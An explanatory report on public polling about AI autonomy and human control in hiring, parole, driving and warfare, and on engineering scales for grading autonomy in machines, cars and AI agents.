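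The missing experiment would compare four descriptions of AI, one narrow and one general, each with and without a person approving its actions. It would need about 1,200 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16, as in the Corion experiments. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 between the effect of autonomy for general AI and its effect for narrow AI, it would need about 4,900.

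### Reasons for rejecting the extinction statement

Another way to find out whether autonomy matters to people is to see whether they mention it unprompted. Rethink Priorities had found in an earlier survey that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. It then presented the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. In this sample 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted the explanations of that group, about 340 people, into themes.

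| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

The 5% is about 17 people, who typically wrote that AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to do harm. Autonomy is only one of the three reasons in that category. Many of the roughly 30 people in the 8.8% thought that an AI must be under human control because it can only do what someone has programmed or told it to do. A smaller number expected regulation to keep it under control.

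The statement probably made "other priorities" a more common reason for disagreeing, since putting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war gives people a ranking to disagree with. The reasons people give may also have little to do with why they disagree. The researchers did not sort the comments of those who agreed, so we don't know how many of them were thinking of a machine acting on its own.

Only about 3% of the whole sample rejected the extinction warning and said that AI will stay under control. Far more people seem to hold a similar view, since 41.5% of Americans in the survey by Eom and colleagues agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. People readily give an opinion on whether AI can act alone when a survey asks, but few of those who reject the warning offer that opinion as their reason.

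## Where people want a human to keep the decision

When pollsters ask Americans about using AI in familiar decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, hardly anyone wants AI to decide alone, and about half don't want it involved at all.

### Hiring, loans and parole

The Rutgers survey that tested Americans' knowledge of AI in summer 2026 also asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole, and priority for a medical procedure. For each, respondents could say AI should play no part, assist a person who makes the final decision, or make the final decision without supervision.

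| Decision | No AI at all | AI assists, a person decides | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 45% to 54% | 34% | Under 10% |
| Parole | 45% to 54% | 26% | Under 10% |
| Loans, college admission, medical priority | 45% to 54% | Not given | Under 10% |

The university's announcement gives only a range for the first answer and an upper limit for the last. Even so, more people reject any use of AI than accept it as an assistant, by at least 11 points for hiring and 19 for parole. Rejection is still more common when the people who would let AI decide alone are added to those who accept it as an assistant, since fewer than 44% accept any role for AI in hiring and fewer than 36% in parole. The three answers on parole add up to less than 90%, so more than one person in ten must have been unsure or given no answer.

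The second and third answers describe the same task and differ only in who makes the final decision, so comparing them is a better test of support for human supervision than most of the experiments on imagined machines. Among people who accept some role for AI, at least 77% want a person to make the final decision in hiring, and at least 72% want this in parole.

The larger group who reject AI even as an assistant must object to more than a lack of supervision, because a person would still be deciding. Some of them may expect busy officials to approve whatever the AI recommends. Others may think AI is unfair. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 23% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, and 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased ones. Both figures are well above the share in the Rutgers survey who would let AI decide alone. The samples and questions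 differ, but many people who think AI could be impartial still seem to want a person in charge.

Katherine Ognyanova of Rutgers thinks people accept AI until it makes "unsupervised decisions that significantly affect human lives", but about half the sample seems not to want even advice from it. The share who would let AI decide alone may be smaller than measured, because the sample was opt-in. If 8% of respondents clicked at random among three or four answers, they would account for 2 or 3 points of that share, which is under 10%.

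Many of the people who don't want AI to judge them still use it. In the same survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. These positions are consistent because people can ignore a chatbot's bad suggestion but not a rejected job application.

### When the AI is more accurate than a person

People may want a human in charge because they expect AI to do the job badly. Gallup (2026) found that Americans still think AI performs worse than people at every task included in both its 2023 and 2026 surveys. Between those years, the share who thought so fell by 7 percentage points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. Most of the shift was towards thinking AI does these things about as well as people, rather than better.

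In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults what they would want to rely on if it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% chose a human alone, and 3% chose AI alone. So 95% wanted a human involved, even if the human were less accurate than the AI.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a sign that people don't trust AI. But an AI and a doctor may make different mistakes, so using both could be more accurate than using the AI alone, even if the AI is more accurate than the doctor. Someone who accepted the proof of the AI's accuracy could still want both. Respondents also said what information they would rely on, not who should decide when the AI and the doctor disagree. Accuracy is less likely to explain the choice of the 14% who would do without the more accurate AI altogether.

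At least 45% of people rejected AI for deciding who gets priority for a medical procedure, but far fewer rejected it for reading scans. Part of the difference must come from Quinnipiac's assumption that the AI is more accurate. The decisions also differ because a later test can show whether a scan contained a tumour, while ranking patients requires judging whose need matters most, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove an AI more accurate at that.

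In the same poll, 80% of Americans said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedule, while 15% said they would be willing. The poll had no option for an AI that draws up the schedule for a human manager to check, so we can't tell how many of the 80% would have accepted that.

CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) describes a survey of 2,500 US adults, also from March. Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading and searching online. They were less comfortable with AI diagnosing illness, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Answers differed only slightly by age.

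CBS suggests that people accept AI for tasks that are impersonal or boring, or that affect them less directly. Taxes are boring too, so the consequences of a mistake probably matter more than tedium. It may also matter whether people can check the work before it takes effect, as they can with proofreading but not with driving. The tasks in the poll differ in both respects, so the results don't show which matters more.

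AI agents that buy or book things for their users fall somewhere between proofreading and driving a taxi, but there is little polling on them. RAB's *AI Adoption Surges as Consumers Allow Systems to Make Decisions for Them* (2026) summarises a global survey by the consulting firm EY, which found that consumers already let AI act on their behalf. The same people could easily want no AI in parole decisions, since a user can usually return the wrong printer ink if an agent orders it.

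### Driverless cars

A driverless car does one job, so generality can hardly be what worries people. AAA, the American motoring organisation, interviewed just over 1,000 drivers in January 2025 and found that 13% would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, up from 9% a year earlier (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, 2025). The share who were afraid to ride in one fell from 66% to 61% (F&I and Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). With samples of about 1,000, both changes are only slightly larger than chance could produce.

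Other polls with different wording found more acceptance. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) comes from the same February survey in which hardly anyone named driverless cars as an example of AI. YouGov asked 1,002 American adults about driverless taxis.

| Pollster | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, or afraid to | 13% | 61% |
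| YouGov | Trust in a driverless taxi | 22% | 74% |
| Pew Research Center | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 23% | 71% |
| YouGov | Comfort riding in a driverless taxi, at least in good weather | 40% | 53% |

The last row combines the 11% who would be comfortable in any conditions with the 29% who would be comfortable only in good weather. In the same poll, 22% had at least a fair amount of trust in driverless taxis. Many people therefore seem willing to ride in good weather in a car they don't much trust. When a poll gives them the chance, a good number of people judge a self-driving car by the driving conditions instead of accepting or rejecting it outright.

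The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) gives even better evidence that the setting matters. Its annual surveys asked licensed drivers with some knowledge of vehicle automation how comfortable they would be riding in fully automated vehicles. Between 2019 and 2025, comfort rose for trains and subways but fell for robotaxis and private cars. A general objection to full autonomy would not explain the rise for trains. People may see less need for a driver on a train because a vehicle on its own track leaves a driver fewer surprises to deal with.

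In the same surveys, drivers increasingly preferred and trusted assistance systems, in which the car helps with steering and speed while the driver supervises. But a malfunction was their most common concern at every level of automation, including those at which a person stays in charge. Part of the fear of driverless cars must therefore be an ordinary fear that machines break down, which having a driver reduces but doesn't remove.

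Comfort with robotaxis has fallen since 2019, but AAA found that fear eased slightly between 2024 and 2025. Comfort may have fallen first and then partly recovered. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) describes attitudes warming further in October. Only 5% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they ever ride in a driverless car, so few people have first-hand experience to go on.

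A June 2026 survey for the Greater London Authority found that 42% of Londoners opposed driverless taxis in the city and 29% supported them. The most common main concern was the cars' ability to respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48%), followed by road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%).

People also object to driverless cars on economic grounds. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that they fear job losses most. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars. Here's Why* (2026) covers a University of California San Diego analysis of a late 2021 Pew survey of 4,631 Americans. Most worried that the technology could lead to job losses, and many thought it could worsen income inequality.

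Given the same price and convenience, 78% of Americans would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one, as would 85% of Britons in a counterpart YouGov survey. Some of them are afraid of driverless taxis, but others may just want help with their luggage. Similarly, people who oppose robotaxis because taxi drivers would lose their jobs are in a sense objecting to autonomy, but they may consider the cars perfectly safe.

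### Military AI

With autonomous weapons, no human makes the decision and the stakes are the highest possible. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examined these two factors separately in a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Finland). Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

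| | AI supports planning | AI advises, a person acts | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | Suggests ways to attack during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

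In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses as more appropriate on average than the lethal ones. Support also fell as AI took over more of the decision, but mainly for lethal uses. Ratings of the three non-lethal uses were fairly close together, while support dropped sharply between an AI that suggests attacks and one that carries them out. The autonomous weapon was the least popular of the six uses in every country.

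People probably do mind autonomy much more when lives are at stake, but the wording of the descriptions exaggerates the pattern. The weapon is described as acting "without human intervention", whereas the drones are described only as controlled by an AI system. Some respondents may not have realised that the drones were supposed to be autonomous. Each of the six descriptions also involves a different job, so people may have been reacting partly to the job.

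Respondents did not generally reject even the autonomous weapon. Its average rating was below the middle of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The middle is 4, although the paper gives 3.5 in one place.) This may be partly because the researchers described the weapon as a defence system. They point out that an offensive weapon would probably have met more opposition from people who object to such weapons on principle.

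Jungherr and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements expressing that objection, for example that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Agreement was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. People who agreed were less supportive of the autonomous weapon, and this link was about eight times as strong as the one for all six uses. But how beneficial people thought AI was for society predicted their support for the weapon about four times as well as agreement did.

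People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some people may see AI as powerful and want their own side to have it. Alternatively, some respondents may give high ratings to whatever they read. That would also help explain why, contrary to the researchers' prediction, people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive.

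Jungherr and colleagues cite older evidence, including a 2016 study by Horowitz, that people who feel more threatened are more willing to support force, defence spending and military innovation. They also cite newer work by Horowitz and Maxey, which found that some opponents of autonomous weapons object on moral grounds, while others' opposition depends on how well the weapons work, so better performance could win over only the second group.

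American polls from March 2026 found more resistance than the nine-country survey. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Opposition reached 69% in Generation Z, while the oldest respondents, born before 1946, were in favour by 47% to 32%. Americans were almost evenly divided on the military using AI for surveillance, which 45% supported and 44% opposed. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) found more support than opposition for limits on the US military's use of AI tools.

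In the nine-country survey, by contrast, Americans' average rating for using AI to identify potential targets was on the favourable side. The wording may explain much of the difference. "Identify potential targets" allows for an officer to choose among them, while "select" suggests the AI has already chosen. News may also have contributed, since the United States reportedly used AI to select targets in its 2026 air strikes on Iran.

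### Misuse or AI acting on its own

Keeping a human in charge only helps if the human means well. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to choose which concerned them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Among those who chose one of the two concerns, the split was 61% to 39%.

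O'Neill concluded from this that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse, but the figures show only that more people put misuse first. Someone whose worry is 9 out of 10 about misuse and 8 about autonomous agents would choose misuse, and so would someone whose worry is 2 about misuse and 0 about agents. The 33% could likewise include people who are only mildly concerned about agents and even less concerned about misuse. So the share of people who fear autonomous AI could be far above 33%, or below it.

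In a CBS News poll that month, which did not make people choose, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. If the two samples are comparable, at least 17% of Americans have this worry but would not choose autonomous agents in Quinnipiac's question, and the actual number could be much larger. Some of the difference may come from CBS asking about harm to "people", which is a lower bar than harm to humanity.

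The two answers in Quinnipiac's question also overlap. If a criminal tells an AI agent to empty other people's bank accounts and leaves it running overnight, the harm involves both human misuse and an AI acting autonomously. A respondent thinking of this case could reasonably give either answer, so someone who chose misuse may still think that autonomy makes misuse so dangerous.

A forced choice is more useful for finding out what people would put first, which matters when governments can't do everything at once. The September warnings had probably put autonomous AI on people's minds more than usual, but more of them still chose misuse. Misuse had the advantage of being familiar, though. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 28% of Americans said they had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated, while few people have watched an AI agent go wrong.

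People can want a human to keep the decision and still be more afraid of humans than of machines, because the human they want deciding is a doctor or a member of a parole board, while the humans they fear are criminals and hostile governments. A law that required a person to approve everything an agent does would protect against an agent that does things its user doesn't want. It would do little about a criminal using an agent, because the criminal would approve every step.

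## How engineers define and grade autonomy

Any rule that keeps a person in charge of an AI agent has to specify which decisions the person makes, and when. Engineers have been working on such specifications since at least the 1970s, first for undersea robots and later for drones, cars and software. Most of their schemes have a top grade similar to "fully autonomous", which nearly always means that a system needs no human help with a particular task under particular conditions. Some engineers doubt that any machine is fully autonomous in a broader sense.

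### From ten levels to four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Many later scales follow their ten levels of automation, which engineers usually quote in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
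| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6, because a level 6 system goes ahead if the person doesn't respond, while a level 5 system waits. Above level 6, the levels differ mostly in how much the person learns about what the system does. A pacemaker is at about level 8, since it doesn't report each pulse but a cardiologist can read its records.

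The scale therefore combines who makes a decision with who knows about the decision. This works well enough for a single decision, but most machines make several kinds. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed grading the automation of four functions separately: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They meant this to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far.

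A program that reads medical scans collects and analyses images almost unaided, but a doctor chooses the treatment and carries it out. When a surgeon steers a robot arm, the surgeon does the looking and deciding, and the arm makes the precise movements. A single scale of autonomy might rate the two systems about equal, although they automate nearly opposite parts of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A doctor using the scan-reading program no longer searches every image but has to judge when to trust the program's results, which is a different skill.

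### Missions and surroundings

Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) explain in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* that independence from people is not enough to grade a machine's autonomy. A washing machine, for example, needs no help during a wash, yet hardly anyone would call it highly autonomous. ALFUS came out of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began holding in 2003 for government agencies and their contractors, mostly people working on military and rescue robots.

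ALFUS has three axes:

- Human independence is how much of the sensing, planning, deciding and acting the machine does for itself. Possible measures include the share of a mission that its onboard computers plan and the time people spend interacting with it.
- Mission complexity depends on such things as deadlines, required precision, cooperation with other machines and how much the machine needs to know.
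- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, light, radio interference and moving objects, among other conditions.

Washing machines score high on independence and low on the other two axes. The independence axis has five reference levels, from remote control through human-led, shared and machine-led operation to "fully autonomous". A project can add its own levels and can, for example, define "shared" as the person contributing between 45% and 55% of the effort.

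Very different machines can have the same total score for mission, environment and independence. Huang and colleagues give three combinations that each total 15, in that order: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. The second machine does a simple job with little help, while the third does a hard job in easy surroundings. An army that needed one of them could hardly use the other instead. Huang and colleagues left open whether the total is useful, and thought a single index would probably be too simple. They also had not settled how to measure some of the abilities behind the scores.

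During the project, the group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability". A machine with the highest degree of this capability completes the most complex missions, adapts to the broadest range of changes and never needs an operator. "Fully autonomous" has a much weaker meaning in the same framework, and a robot vacuum that steers around furniture qualifies. NIST's terminology volume defines it as a way of operating in which a machine completes its assigned mission "within a defined scope" without human intervention, while adapting to conditions.

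### Driverless cars

The best-known levels are for cars and come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE, a professional association of engineers, first issued it in 2014, and the April 2021 edition was still current in March 2026.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong | Works only in set conditions |
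|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1 | Person and system, one task each | Person | Person | Yes |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | No |

At level 3 the person may stop watching the road but has to be ready to take over. At level 4 the person can sleep. If the car fails or is about to leave the conditions it was built for, it brings itself to a safe stop, perhaps by pulling onto the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

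Those conditions are the car's operational design domain. They can include road type, weather, time of day, speed and geographic area. According to SAE, an accurate description of a system at levels 1 to 4 must give both its level and its operational design domain. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at level 4 for decades because little can get in their way, while a level 3 car that can handle open roads and bad weather is harder to build. The levels therefore describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, and SAE warns against treating level 4 as better than level 3 or inventing grades such as 2.5. In a YouGov poll, 29% of Americans said they would be comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, a condition that in effect sets an operational design domain.

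Level 5, "full driving automation", means the car can drive itself wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could drive. It may still pull over and wait out a blizzard that such a person couldn't drive through either. A self-driving taxi that works only inside one city is level 4, however well it drives, and SAE says calling it "fully automated" is incorrect.

SAE holds that no set of tests could determine a car's automation level, so the manufacturer assigns the level according to what the system is designed to do. A level 4 prototype is still level 4 when a safety driver sits behind the wheel, and a person who falls asleep in a level 3 car is still responsible for taking over. The levels therefore define who is supposed to do what but are poor evidence of what people actually do.

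SAE advises against the word "autonomous", partly because people use it inconsistently. Some reserve it for level 5, some apply it at every level, and some American state laws apply it from about level 3. The word also doesn't indicate whether a car depends on outside help. SAE would call a car that needs data from other vehicles or a control centre "cooperative". SAE also objects that autonomy means self-government, while even the most advanced car follows its algorithms and its users' commands. At every level, the driving task that SAE grades excludes decisions such as where to go and when to leave.

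A level 4 or 5 car that obeys commands may still delay handing over control when a passenger asks for it. That seems sensible if the passenger asks halfway through a fast bend, but it means the most respected standard in the field allows exceptions to "the user is in command."

### Engineers who reject levels

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels and concluded that they were of little use to designers.

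The board's main reason was that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people may control one while the computer controls another. A drone's computer can hold its course while an operator picks out what to photograph. The drone is then at two levels at once, and the division of control may change when it lands. A designer who aims for "level 6" also tends to concentrate on the computer and neglect the operator. The board blamed this for brittle machines that needed extra staff whenever something unexpected happened.

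The board wanted designers to ask instead who does each piece of thinking, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and how this changes over the mission. It also wanted them to consider the trade-offs of each choice. For example, a program that finds the best plan for the situations its designers expected may perform badly in unexpected ones.

Besides criticising levels of autonomy, the board denied that any system, or any soldier, is fully autonomous, because people supervise every system to some degree. This is a fair description of an army, where even a soldier alone on patrol has orders, but it is weaker as a general claim. If launching a machine a week earlier counts as supervising it, the claim rules out very little. A computer worm that keeps spreading after its author loses control of it seems to have no supervisor. The board also had a reason to be reassuring, because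 its task was to help the military use autonomy more aggressively, and it thought fears of uncontrolled machines were hindering this.

A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, gave a better account of what goes wrong with a single scale. They split autonomy in two. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. Neither guarantees the other, and each combination has its own problem:

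| | Little freedom from control | Much freedom from control |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability to manage alone | People have to do most of the work | People trust it too much |
| High ability to manage alone | People make too little use of it | People may not understand what it is doing |

The early Mars rovers belong in the bottom left. They could do more by themselves than NASA let them, because a mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely. A weak program with permission to send payments would be in the top right. No single ordering from "less autonomous" to "more autonomous" can place these two cases properly, since the rovers had more capability but less permission than the program.

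Bradshaw and colleagues consider full autonomy "barely possible", since no machine or person can do every task competently in every situation. Their example is a thermostat, which runs itself well at home but would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Even a Navy SEAL, who looks independent, depends on a team and the rest of the Navy. They add that a machine working alone changes people's jobs instead of ending them, because somebody still has to set its goals and notice when it goes wrong.

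The argument refutes the idea of autonomy without limits, but not full autonomy within stated limits, which is all that NIST meant by "fully autonomous". SAE's level 5 is also limited to what a competent driver could manage. Bradshaw and colleagues expected even the brightest machines to remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future. That forecast is now dated, since a chatbot can easily switch from questions about a lease to questions about a rash. Their distinction between ability and freedom doesn't depend on the forecast, and it applies fairly well to AI agents.

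The two critiques are not fully independent. Bradshaw and colleagues were responding to the board and quote it at length, and the board had cited earlier work by one of them, David Woods. But others have raised similar doubts based on evidence about how people work with machines. In an exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that existing models of levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and real life.

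A commentary in eVTOL News, an aviation publication, treats autonomy as a yes-or-no matter instead of grading it. It argues that for any one task, either someone supervises the system or nobody does. This definition is simple, but it is hard to apply to Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, because a person with thirty seconds to object is supervising the machine only if they are at the desk.

### Scales for AI agents

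Researchers who grade AI have mostly kept the levels used for vehicles and applied them to software. In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues grade autonomy from 0 to 5 by the AI's role, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade it by the user's role in "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" (2025).

| Level | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
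| 0 | No AI | Not used |
| 1 | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Agent | Observer |

The two schemes use some of the same words differently. In Morris and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is an AI that gives substantial help when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is the person, whom the agent asks for advice while it leads the work. A report that an AI system "works at the consultant level" could therefore mean level 2 in the first scheme, where the person is in charge, or level 3 in the second, where the agent is.

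Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from performance and generality because capability allows autonomy but doesn't require it. A model good enough to act as an expert can still serve as a tool, and people may prefer that for some tasks. Feng and colleagues similarly treat autonomy as a design decision. A developer can use a very capable model to build an agent that stops at every step.

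Feng and colleagues' top two levels matter most for supervision. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck or needs permission for an action, such as making a payment. An observer can watch and press an emergency stop, but has no other part in the work. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the approver's consent corresponds to level 5 and the observer's role to level 7 or 8.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately. This addresses part of the Defense Science Board's complaint, since a system no longer has to be "advanced" or "basic" in every respect. The scores also cover some of what ALFUS's mission and environment axes cover, because efficacy depends on the setting in which a system acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Waymo car a 4 for autonomy, which happens to match its SAE level. But autonomy still gets only one score, so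 an agent that edits files freely but asks before spending money has to get a compromise between the scores those two behaviors would get separately.

### Measuring autonomy in use

The AI scales, like SAE's, mostly describe a system's design. By 2026 researchers were also measuring what agents do, and their two main methods correspond closely to Bradshaw and colleagues' two senses of autonomy.

Task length is a measure of self-sufficiency. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, introduced the usual version in 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then see which tasks an AI agent can finish alone. The agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of roughly this form, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how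 fast success falls off:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If an agent has a horizon of four hours and *b* is 1, it would finish 80% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of sixteen-hour ones. The agent may take ten minutes to do a task that takes a human four hours, and it will fail at half of such tasks, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean someone can safely leave it alone for four hours.

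Researchers use usage records to see whether people let an agent work alone, which a long horizon also does not show. They measure self-directedness by how long agents run before stopping, how often users approve actions one at a time, and how often users interrupt. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were more likely than new users to let it act without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often.

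The experienced users approved fewer commands individually but interrupted more often, probably because they had changed how they supervise. A new user who approves every command has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse permission instead. A user who has turned approvals off has to step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users would therefore seem careless if judged only by their approvals, or distrustful if judged only by their interruptions.

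Even together, both counts don't show whether a programmer reads each command or clicks "yes" without looking. Measuring the time between request and click would help, though someone may also click quickly because they have seen the same harmless command many times. New and experienced users probably also give agents different work, so the tasks may explain part of any difference between the two groups.

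### One coding agent, three grades

Suppose a programmer spends five minutes asking an agent to add a search box to an online shop. The agent works for six hours on a private copy of the site, reading code, editing files and running tests without asking anyone. It keeps a log that the programmer can open. When it stops, the programmer reads the changes for ten minutes and approves them, and the agent puts them on the live site.

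On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, each edit is at level 8, because the agent acts and the programmer can find out by looking at the log. Publishing is at level 5, because it needs approval. An average of 6.5 would not describe either action accurately.

ALFUS was designed for physical machines, so it fits this case only loosely, but its axes still apply. The agent is highly independent, because the programmer was involved for 15 of 375 minutes, or 4%. The mission is moderately complex. The environment is easy, because nothing in the private copy changes unless the agent changes it. Reasonable scores out of 10 might be 9 for independence, 6 for the mission and 2 for the environment, an average of 5.7.

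For Feng and colleagues, the programmer is an approver, so the agent is at level 4 of 5.

These grades could be put down to different units, like miles and kilometres. Changing the arrangement shows that the disagreement is deeper.

| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | ALFUS (independence, mission, environment) | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 8 for editing, 5 for publishing | 9, 6, 2 | 4 |
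| The agent publishes first and tells the programmer afterwards | 8 for editing, 7 for publishing | 9, 6, 2 | 5 |
| Other programmers keep changing the same code | 8 for editing, 5 for publishing | 9, 6, 6 | 4 |

A shop owner would care most about the change that lets the agent publish by itself, because a bad edit can now reach customers before anyone has read it. Feng and colleagues' grade rises to the top of the scale, and Sheridan and Verplank's grade for publishing rises by two levels. The ALFUS scores hardly change if independence is measured by time, because the programmer's share of the time falls only from 4% to a little over 1%. A measure that gave more weight to important decisions would better reflect the change.

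In the last row, the agent has to cope with code that changes while it works. Its average ALFUS score rises from 5.7 to 7, but its ratings on the other two schemes stay the same because the programmer's role hasn't changed. Yet the agent is more likely to fail in this case, and a test result from the private copy would be least reliable.

None of the schemes would detect that a programmer was approving the changes without reading them. The programmer would still be classed as an approver, just as the person asleep in the level 3 car is still classed as the one who should take over. ALFUS would record ten fewer minutes of human involvement, but it would also do so if the programmer read the changes quickly.

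### Whether "fully autonomous" means anything

It has a usable meaning in most of the schemes, though not always the same one.

| Scheme | Does it mean anything? | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Yes, at level 10 | The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Only one function at a time | The top level on all four functions of a task |
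| ALFUS | Yes | Completing an assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention |
| SAE International | "Full driving automation" does; "autonomous" is a word to avoid | Driving anywhere a competent person could |
| Defense Science Board | No | People supervise every system to some degree |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | Hardly | Ability always depends on the task and situation |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, at level 5 | The AI acts as an agent |
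| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Yes, at the top of the autonomy scale | Acting without outside control, whatever the system's range or effect |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, at level 5 | The user can only watch or stop the agent |

Engineers who call a system fully autonomous have usually fixed its task first. In ALFUS, somebody assigns the mission, and a passenger tells a level 5 car where to go. Only Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 comes close to what campaigners mean by autonomy, which is AI acting with no human supervision, but it applies to one kind of decision at a time. The observer in Feng and colleagues' scale has an emergency stop, which many people would count as supervision, at least while someone is watching.

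The choice of scheme would matter a great deal in a law. A ban on "fully autonomous AI" that used NIST's definition could cover a robot vacuum. If the ban used Feng and colleagues' top level, it would clearly cover the coding agent once it could publish by itself, but whether it covered the vacuum would depend on whether emptying the dustbin counts as involvement. A ban that used level 10 would cover neither, since each of them stops when its owner tells it to.

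## How AI researchers and engineers judge the danger

Scales of autonomy measure how much a machine does without help, not how dangerous it is. Researchers have surveyed AI specialists about danger, and in two of these surveys they asked the public the same questions. In both, the specialists were less worried overall than the public, but they agreed that misuse by criminals is a serious risk. One of the largest disagreements was about machines that do a single job alone, such as driving, which specialists tend to consider fairly safe.

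### American experts and the American public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two Pew surveys from 2024. One covered 5,410 US adults from Pew's random panel, and the other covered 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at 21 AI conferences. The figures on major harm come from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

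| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
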